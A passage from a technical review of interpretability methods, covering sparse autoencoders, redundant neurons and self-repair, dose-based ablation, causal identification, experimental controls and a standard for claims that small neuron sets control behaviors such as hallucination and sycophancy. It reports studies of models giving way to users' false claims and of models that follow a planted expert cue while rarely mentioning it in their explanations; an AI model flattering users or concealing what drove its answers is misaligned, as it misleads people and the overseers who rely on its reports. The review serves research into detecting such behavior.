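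Vaddi and Vaddi ran the closest existing check on unrelated tasks. Their scaling experiment hardly changed error rates on tasks such as labeling the sentiment of financial news, which counts against widespread damage in the models they tested. They suggest that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behavior being measured. But they chose their neurons somewhat differently and did not measure compliance, so their experiment does not show that the same neurons can raise compliance without affecting other tasks.

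A shared tendency to comply is probably the best of the four explanations for now, though the evidence for it is thin. More than one of the explanations could be true. For example, a real compliance factor could account for a small effect near α = 1, and unnatural activations could add to that effect at α = 3.

### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

If features overlap in the same neurons, researchers can try to intervene on the features instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given a model's activations h, a basic SAE computes a list of feature strengths f and uses them to build an approximation ĥ:

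f = max(0, Wh + b)
ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the offsets b and c to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most feature strengths at zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The list f is usually several times longer than h, so an SAE can have many more features than the model has neurons at that point.

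In the three-feature example, an ideal SAE would have d₁, d₂ and d₃ as the columns of D. Subtracting f₁d₁ from the activations would then erase feature 1 when it was active and change nothing when feature 2 or 3 was active alone, which deleting neuron 1 cannot do.

SAEs fitted to real models also leave an error, h − ĥ. If a researcher replaces h with an edited reconstruction, the model loses whatever was in that error, and the result mixes the effects of the edit and the loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose 2026 survey covers 138 studies of SAEs, describe an edit that avoids this by adding only D(f′ − f) to the original activations, where f′ is the edited list.

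According to the survey, an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding a unique set of features, or the intended one. One reason is absorption. Suppose one feature marks words beginning with S and another marks the word "short". An SAE that activates both on "short", each with a strength of 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. A second SAE could combine both directions in the feature for "short" and leave the S feature at zero. The reconstruction would be identical and the penalty only λ, so training would favor the second SAE.

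Shi and colleagues describe an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in which a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". Removing a separate feature for the word "short" greatly lowered the model's score for the correct first letter. A researcher who removed only the S feature would have seen no effect on "short" and might have concluded that the model did not represent the word's first letter.

The design of the SAE also matters. In one artificial test that Shi and colleagues report, SAEs had to recover 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but closely matched only three of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. Researchers have no list of correct directions for a language model, so they cannot tell from the reconstruction alone whether an SAE has found them.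 However, SAE features are not arbitrary. In another test, 94 percent of the features in one SAE had a fairly close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish useful features from those the model itself uses, and say that a feature can remain useful for control even when the explanation of what it does is wrong. Even success at changing a specific fact or attribute may be weak evidence about the features. On one such test, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with directions frozen at their random starting values scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. But trained features did much better than random ones on a more detailed test of how GPT-2 picks out a name in a sentence.

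Researchers may not always need SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose "are" after "The parents" but "is" after "The parent". They ranked the feed-forward neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their mean activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. It took about as many SAE features to do equally well.

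So polysemanticity does not prevent a small set of neurons from controlling a behavior. But verb agreement is much narrower than compliance, and the experiment did not test what else the 200 neurons do. They could be necessary and sufficient for agreement on these sentences and still contribute to many other tasks.

### Being a cause without being specific

A neuron with several functions can still cause one behavior. If the model would have answered differently had the neuron taken a different value within its normal range, the neuron helped cause the answer, whatever else it does. Cavus and colleagues apply this distinction when they describe H-neurons as causally effective but not uniquely localized. Their evidence for the causal effect is weak, but their reasoning is sound.

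Calling a neuron a cause of one behavior leaves out how much else would change if a researcher deleted it. In the three-feature example, deleting neuron 1 affects feature 1 four times as much as it affects either of the others. Deleting neuron 2 has no effect on feature 1 and equal effects on features 2 and 3. Both neurons are causes of feature 2, but a researcher who knew only that would not know that deleting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

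A list of neurons also leaves out the pattern of activity across them. Neuron 1 has an activation of −1/2 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so only neuron 2's activation differs between them. Something similar may occur in language models. Cavus and colleagues cite a study which found that "safety neurons" overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness, but that the two behaviors involved different activation patterns. Multiplying all the shared neurons by the same α could therefore change both behaviors. To change only one, a developer would need to know which pattern produces it.

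## What can ablation show when other parts of the network compensate?

One neuron can serve several functions, but one function can also have several neurons, any of which would be enough. Suppose that a model repeats a user's false claim whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and that the claim activates both. This arrangement is called an OR gate. In the earlier example, where the user says that 18−12 is 5, it gives these results:

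| Run | Neuron A | Neuron B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim, no intervention | on | on | 5 |
| Wrong claim, remove A | off | on | 5 |
| Wrong claim, remove B | on | off | 5 |
| Wrong claim, remove both | off | off | 6 |
| Neutral prompt, no intervention | off | off | 6 |
| Neutral prompt, patch A from wrong claim | on | off | 5 |
| Neutral prompt, patch B from wrong claim | off | on | 5 |

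If either of two neurons were enough to produce the answer, a researcher who removed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Patching either one into the neutral run reveals its role. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an AND gate, which needs both inputs, has the opposite problem. Removing either input changes the answer, but adding only one to the neutral run has no effect.

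Automated searches have the same problem. A search that tries removing A first finds no effect, leaves A out, and then finds that B is essential. If it tries removing B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three search methods on a small model with an OR gate. Two found only one of the inputs and the third found neither. Finding only one input resembles the arbitrary selection between H-neurons with similar scores under an L1 penalty.

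OR gates also seem to occur in trained models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 Small both by removing connections from a normal run and by restoring them in a corrupted one. They counted a connection as part of an OR gate if only the second search found it. Removing one such connection had little effect, as expected from how the connections were selected. More informatively, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates tended to join components with different functions.

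### The Hydra effect

In the OR gate, neuron B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In a real transformer, later components may also change what they do after an ablation and partly restore the output. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes one form of it.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two quantities for each layer of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when a researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets the later layers respond. If later layers depended on the missing information, the total effect should be at least as large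 as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

Later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost score. So if a middle layer had added 10 points directly, removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

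The response was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. (This measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete.)

It is puzzling that a model would compensate for damage that never happens in ordinary use. One suggested cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. It cannot be the only cause, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensates.

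### Rescaling and anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several families of models and tested them on general text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

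Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One is layer normalization. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, then

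change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, S/S′ is 1.02, and no other component compensates for the head. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling hides more than a third of the head's contribution. If S/S′ were 1.06 instead, the score would rise by 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to obtain it. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in a small model, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 percent when they used its mean output, and 100 percent when they set it to zero.

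In the other mechanism, neurons partly cancel what an earlier component adds. If a head adds 1 point to an answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation stops the neuron from erasing the head's contribution.

On any one token, a few neurons can do much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. But the neurons differ between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of tokens. A short list of neurons that compensate on one prompt therefore doesn't apply to the behavior in general.

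### Backup heads

The best-studied case of self-repair occurs in GPT-2 Small on a simple task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that do more of the copying when those three are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

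To check that the backups were responsible, they removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This control is useful for any ablation because it measures how much of the effect later components have hidden.

Gong and colleagues also show why removing one component at a time can fail to find a backup. A head that is inactive until another head disappears can look exactly like one that never does anything. They therefore removed the main heads first and ranked the others by

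growth = effect of removing a head without the main heads − effect of removing it with them

This ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 when heads were removed one at a time from the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. On other tasks and groups of heads in the same model, the growth score predicted much less well which heads repaired the damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

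### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components already respond to the main one in the intact model, rather than switching on when it fails, as the word "backup" suggests. Ablation changes the signal they respond to, and so changes how much they add or subtract. On this view, anti-erasure is the usual form of self-repair, not one mechanism among several.

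A single ablation can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, because it tests only one altered value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the main component's activation in steps. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement shown to the model and a′ on its opposite, they define the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v then corresponds to a dose of

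λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. At 0, its activation favors neither.

For example, suppose that a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. For the true statement, m is 5 and Δ is −2. For the false one, m is the same but Δ is +2. The common types of ablation then give very different doses:

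| Intervention | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to the mean, if the mean is 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Value from some other true statement | about 6 | about +1 | about −1 |
| Value from some other false statement | about 4 | about −1 | about +1 |

Zero is far outside the neuron's range on this pair of statements. If each unit of activation raises the score of "True" relative to "False" by one point, ablating the neuron to zero lowers that score by 6 points on the true statement and 4 on the false one. This makes the right answer less likely on the true statement and more likely on the false one. A researcher who tested only true statements would conclude that the neuron is essential, while one who tested only false statements would conclude that the model does better without it.

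Mean ablation is safer on average but can still go wrong on individual pairs. If a pair's activations are 5.6 and 5.4, replacing the first statement's activation with a mean of 5 gives a dose of −5, because the two activations are so close together. In Ahmad and colleagues' test of GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of one head fell outside the natural range on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

### A law for compensation

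Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to the dose. Their measure, E, is how much the margin for the right verdict falls when they give a later component the value it would have on the opposite statement, with the dose still in place. A positive E means that the component supports the verdict and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that, for doses between −1 and +1,

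E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that comes from other sources, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the main neuron. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it pushes less toward the verdict, or more against it, when the main neuron's signal is strong. A component with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes the signal on.

One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B is a clear example of a counterweight. In the intact model, it opposes the right verdict by about 2.9 points. When the researchers gave the main neurons their values from the opposite statement, it opposed the verdict by only about 0.5 points. The neuron had only reduced its existing opposition, but an observer who saw only the ablation might think it had begun to support the right verdict to compensate.

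In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers tested 81 later components, of which 54 were single feed-forward neurons. They report that 68 of the 81 follow the law, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A component qualified if its slope γ was reliably different from zero, even if its response was not a straight line. A separate test supports a roughly linear response, since lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at −½ and +½. But interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted those points better, so the true response is smooth and slightly curved.

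The law also holds only over a narrow range, because most components' responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Ablation to zero can be described as a dose of −5, but the law does not predict its effect. The researchers selected the components by whether their output vectors promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

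On the GPT-2 naming task, seven of the ten later heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They included five of the seven backup heads tested. The strongest counterweight by far was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever answer the model favors.

This seems to contradict Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups, but much of their evidence fits both views. They found that removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A head that always offsets part of the main head's contribution can produce the same pattern. Suppose a main head contributes C = 10 and a second head contributes B = 6 − 0.4C, which is 2, for a total of 12. Removing the main head raises B to 6, so the total falls by 6. Removing only the second head lowers the total by 2. Removing both lowers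 it by 12, or 1.5 times the sum of the separate effects, although the second head followed the same rule throughout.

Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads, which looks more like a proportional response than a switch. Still, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation. Both mechanisms may exist, and researchers would have to test each component at several doses of ablation to tell them apart.

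### One or two neurons behind a verdict

The same experiments produced one of the strongest results in favor of small sets of neurons. The models had to judge a statement by answering "True" or "False". One neuron in Llama-3-8B, out of about 460,000, and two in each of the other models carried more than half of the verdict:

| Model | Neurons swapped | Margin before | Margin after | Share of the margin |
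|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues added up the margin for the right word over the true and false statements in each pair. To measure the neurons' share of this total, they gave the neurons their values from the opposite statement. This is good evidence because the neurons take these values naturally and the later layers were free to compensate. Self-repair evidently does not prevent one neuron from having a large effect.

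Even so, the swap did not reverse the models' verdicts on average, because half of the margin in favor of the right word remained. The average verdict changed only when the researchers pushed the neurons well beyond their natural values. So one neuron can be the largest single influence on an answer without determining it.

A verdict of this kind is also much narrower than hallucination. Every prompt had the same wording, and the model chose between two words at one position. The Llama neuron's output vector promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so the neuron may help put a judgment into words at the last step rather than help determine whether the statement is true. One could test this by asking the model to answer "A" for true statements and "B" for false ones. If the neuron represents the judgment, swapping its value should have a similar effect on which letter the model chooses.

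Hallucination has no such pair of words, because the false tokens in an invented bookstore, date or citation have little in common. There is often no natural opposite prompt either, so it is hard even to define a dose. The researchers also kept only the pairs of statements that each model judged correctly, so the experiment examines how models express correct verdicts, not why they make errors.

### When an ablation has little effect

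If removing a set of neurons changes nothing, the neurons may be irrelevant, other neurons may be doing the same job, or later components may have made up for the loss. This matters for the H-neurons because several studies found that setting them to zero barely changed the models' accuracy. Most of the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, so the two groups could plausibly act as an OR gate, where either group is enough to produce the behavior.

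Removing a redundant neuron can have no effect, just like removing an irrelevant one, so a comparison with random neurons may not distinguish the two. A researcher could remove the H-neurons together with the neurons whose activity correlates most with theirs, and compare this with removing an equally large random set. To look for self-repair, the researcher could remove the H-neurons while holding all later layers at their original outputs. If the model's preference for a false answer still did not change, the H-neurons would have no direct influence on it, though they might have an indirect one through the later layers.

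However, compensation can't be assumed to explain every failed ablation. In Nguyen's replication, setting the H-neurons to zero lowered compliance with misleading passages by 1.8 points, from 66 percent. If self-repair had hidden 70 percent of the effect, as in the middle layers of Chinchilla, the full effect would be about 6 points. This estimate is crude because the 70 percent refers to scores, not rates of behavior, but it suggests that the H-neurons would not be the main source of compliance even after accounting for ordinary self-repair.

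When an ablation has a weak effect, the reason matters more for localizing the behavior than for controlling it. If the rest of the network compensates, the ablation has failed to control the behavior, whatever the ablated neurons did before. For localization, the type of compensation matters, because a backup that becomes active only after the ablation is not part of the unmodified model's mechanism, while both inputs to an OR gate are.

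### When an ablation has a large effect

A large effect is usually more informative than a small one, because compensation tends to shrink effects. But ablation can also produce a large effect by putting the network in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding ablation to zero, which disturbs the length of the residual stream vector most, or holding the normalization factor fixed. When Gong and colleagues held the factor fixed, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of self-repair in that case.

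Activation scaling raises the same concern. For the neuron with activations of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, reducing α from 1 to about 0.67 on the true statement is enough to match the false one. Setting α to 0 gives a dose of −5, and setting it to 3 gives +13. The H-neurons may behave differently, since ablating a neuron to zero changes little if its activation is often close to zero. Gao and colleagues could check this by reporting where the scaled activations for each α fall within the range seen on ordinary text.

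In the sycophancy experiments, Chen, Ying and colleagues patched the opinion heads with outputs that the heads produce naturally, while Liu and colleagues set their 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B to zero. Repeating Liu and colleagues' test with the values the neurons have when nobody challenges the answer would show whether the effect depends on setting them to zero.

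## What evidence should a claim of neural control meet?

Whether an intervention uses natural activations is only one of the things that determine what it can prove. The kind of question matters too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to interpretability and stress that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, but the distinctions work equally well for sycophancy:

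| Rung | Question about a set of neurons | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model gives way to the user? | A researcher can read the behavior from these activations | Whether the model uses them |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model gives way? | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether these neurons are the mechanism, and what happens on new kinds of prompt |
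| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model gave way, would it have held firm with different activations? | The change would have altered this answer | Other prompts |

A claim that certain neurons can be used to detect a behavior needs evidence from the first rung, and a claim that changing them controls the behavior needs evidence from the second. A claim that the behavior is localized in those neurons needs evidence from the upper two rungs, because it concerns what produced the unmodified model's answers.

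A researcher can run a language model again on the same prompt with one activation altered, whereas a doctor can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, which seems too pessimistic when the researcher has fully specified the change. The hard part is choosing the change. "If the model had not deferred to the user" could mean setting a neuron to zero, to its mean or to its value on a neutral prompt, and these can lead to different answers.

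### Why a sufficient cause may not be the mechanism

Suppose that copying a set of activations into a neutral run makes the model agree with a false claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that this shows the set is sufficient to change the output. It doesn't show that the set is necessary, since the model might agree without it, or unique, since another set might also work.

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how identifiability can fail in an OR gate, where either neuron A or neuron B is enough to produce the behavior. The candidate explanations are A alone, B alone, or both. For each one, a researcher can remove whatever the explanation leaves out and the model will still give all the same answers. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size.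 The researcher can settle the question only by also turning on each neuron separately in a neutral run. Either neuron then produces the behavior, which rules out both single-neuron explanations because each implies that turning on the other neuron would do nothing.

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal such a difference.

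### What published papers disclose

An experiment supports a causal claim only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching. The chosen components must include every causal route, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the score must measure the intended behavior.

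Lin and Liu, who argue that "validation is not identification", audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a good validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as causal support in its own right, and three more did so to some extent.

The audit is small, and one person did all the coding. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict criterion, because a paper can discuss its assumptions under another heading. A second audit of 30 papers again found no such section, but this adds very little because its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would not appear.

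In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as a possible counterfactual claim but many researchers use to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

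Lin and Liu's remedy takes little work. They recommend that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. In the H-neuron study, for example, Gao and colleagues could have stated the assumption that tripling the activations does not cause general damage to the model, and said which results would still hold if it did.

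### Choosing a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for chance matches. Testing a language model's neurons for links to a behavior carries the same risk. If none of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B had anything to do with the behavior, testing each one at the usual 5 percent level would still produce about 17,400 false positives.

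Correcting for the number of tests removes only this kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends applying the whole method to copies of the network with random weights. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. Probes on 100 random copies could do it too, and their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the trained network at any layer. Presumably, probes can still detect words such as "awful" after they pass through random layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers outperformed the random copies.

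A useful test of H-neurons as detectors would compare them with a classifier trained on the activations of a copy of Gemma with random weights. The copy still receives the rare names in a question about an obscure person. If its classifier detected the original model's errors almost as well as the H-neurons do, the signal would come mostly from the text. The test doesn't require retraining the language model, and 20 random copies are enough to obtain a p-value below 0.05.

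Random copies are less useful for testing neural control, because they have no sensible behavior to change. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes an experimental control that removes only the variable under test. The experiments put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether they still used the cue internally while explaining.

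In the strongest case, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Intervening on it also had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. Many studies would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the cue labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction had no information about which cue went with which question, but it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The relevant quantity is the difference:

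specific effect = effect of the real direction − effect of the direction fitted to shuffled labels

At most 39 percent of the original effect was specific to the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiment did not establish that the model used the cue, which is a weaker claim than saying the model did not use it. A fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Researchers should report these amounts, because two directions of equal length can change activations by different amounts.

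Neurons selected by a classifier fitted to shuffled labels would also be a better control for scaling H-neurons than random neurons, most of which contribute too little for a fair comparison. The L1 penalty should still favor neurons with large contributions, but the selection should no longer depend on whether they are related to false answers.

Another control would scale neurons that correlate strongly with the H-neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose this as a stronger version of their random-neuron test but leave it for future work. If the correlated neurons had the same effect, the H-neurons would be interchangeable members of a larger group. If the correlated neurons had no effect, that would strengthen the evidence that the H-neurons are special.

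### A standard for each claim

Cavus and colleagues offer their five diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons, and Barez and colleagues propose a general framework for evaluating interpretability claims. A standard for broad behaviors also has to distinguish between claims of control, localization, and a single underlying mechanism. Showing that a behavior is localized in a set of neurons requires evidence that those neurons control it, along with further evidence. Showing that one mechanism underlies a broad behavior requires evidence of localization for each form of that behavior.

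| Claim | What researchers should show | Failure this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The set beats equally many random neurons and a network with random weights | The information is everywhere, or already in the text |
| Detection | It works on new subjects and tasks | The classifier recognizes a dataset, difficult questions or an answer format |
| Control | The effect exceeds that of a matched control | Any disturbance of that size would do the same |
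| Control | It occurs at activations found on ordinary text | The intervention creates a state the model never enters |
| Control | Other abilities and related behaviors survive | The model is simply damaged |
| Control | Someone has read a sample of the outputs | The scoring program or judge has made a mistake |
| Control | Researchers fixed the set and strength before the final test | They have picked the luckiest of many attempts |
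| Localization | The set accounts for most of the natural difference in behavior | A minor contributor passes for the mechanism |
| Localization | It is both necessary and sufficient | Backups hide a cause, or an artificial route creates one |
| Localization | Correlated neurons do not work equally well | The set is an arbitrary stand-in for its neighbors |
| Localization | New samples and settings select much the same set | The list is an accident of the data or method |
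| One mechanism | The same neurons matter, in the same order, for every form of the behavior | One score combines several mechanisms |
| One mechanism | The set is separable from the mechanisms of other behaviors | The neurons support everything the model does |
| One mechanism | The result holds in several models | It is a peculiarity of one training run |

Small sets of neurons can meet the demanding standards of necessity and sufficiency. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that are influential on the same prompts. One group, with six neurons in six layers, promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, a large change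 given that the average probability was 0.57. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

For the opposite test, they kept these six neurons and four others that are influential on a wide range of prompts. They set the remaining 86,006 feed-forward neurons in the six layers to zero, and the probability changed by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed their combined effect.

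The six neurons are sufficient only for the contribution of those feed-forward layers, since the attention heads and the other 26 layers still worked normally. Most of the behaviors that Shilov and colleagues found are also narrow, such as closing a parenthesis, completing "each other" or adding two numbers. On new prompts, their groups of neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer 10.3 percent of the time, and of at least twelve layers 3.3 percent of the time. The search may have missed some groups, and other predictions may depend on many more neurons. The study therefore shows that a claim of neural control can meet the standard, but it gives little reason to expect that claims about hallucination will.

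### Showing that a set is specific

Showing that an intervention leaves one ability intact is weaker evidence of specificity than it seems. Suppose that removing some neurons stops a model from solving algebra problems but not from spelling. The neurons might be specific to algebra, or algebra might be easier to disrupt than spelling.

Neuroscientists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs task 1 much more than task 2, and damage to another part does the reverse. For example, some patients have trouble producing speech but understand it fairly well, while others with damage elsewhere speak fluently but understand poorly. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns, because the harder task would then be the more impaired one in both groups.

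In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, steering along the direction for praise or for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior and hardly affected the other. A comparable test for H-neurons would need to show that they affect compliance but not, say, translation, and that a second set of neurons does the reverse.

Even a double dissociation does not show that each set has only one function. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, deleting neuron 1 mainly harms feature 1 and deleting neuron 2 mainly harms feature 2. This is a double dissociation, but neuron 1 still carries part of feature 2.

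The type of ablation also affects how specific a set appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested sets of neurons that two methods had selected for particular tasks. For one method, the sets were equally necessary whether the neurons were zeroed or replaced with their means, but the measured gap in specificity was 29 points with zeros and 36 with means. Zeroing the neurons may do some general damage that also affects unrelated tasks.

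### Measuring the behavior

A change in behavior can have more than one cause, even when the scoring is correct. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a model prefers its own answer from how far a user's claim moves it:

lead after the claim = lead before the claim − push

If a model favors its own answer by 4 points (the lead) and the user's opinion shifts the scores 3 points toward the user's answer (the push), the model keeps its answer. If the lead is only 2 points, the same push changes the answer. A model can therefore appear less sycophantic because it has become more certain, even if the user's opinion affects its scores just as much. Scaling neurons could have the same effect, so researchers should report the lead and the push as well as the number of changed answers.

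Yao and colleagues used this method on 13 versions of models from five training lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, but every tuned version gave in more often than its base model did.

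This is evidence against a single mechanism for both kinds of sycophancy, as is the earlier finding that they depend on mostly different heads. It is not conclusive, because tuning could connect an existing mechanism to a new trigger. The evidence on base models also conflicts. Yao and colleagues note that Genadi's group found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when merely challenged.

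### Applying the standard

The table applies the tests for control and localization to five claims. The claim about the toxic neurons is that DPO works mainly by making them less active. "Mixed" means results differ between tests, and "not run" means there is no clear published result.

| Test | H-neurons | Qwen second-guessing neurons | Opinion heads | Toxic neurons | True/false verdict neurons |
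|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | Met, with a small effect | Not run | Met | Not run | Met |
| Correlated components | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Realistic activations | Not run | Not run | Met | Met | Met |
| Necessity | Failed (under 3%) | Met (all of 11 cases) | Met (86.5%) | Not run | Failed (verdict survives) |
| Sufficiency | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed (2.5–24%) | Failed (26–28%) |
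| Related useful behavior survives | Not run | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Stable selection | Failed | Mixed | Met | Not run | Met |
| Transfer to other tasks | Mixed | Met | Mixed | Not run | Not run |
| Transfer to other models | Met | Mixed | Met | Failed | Met |
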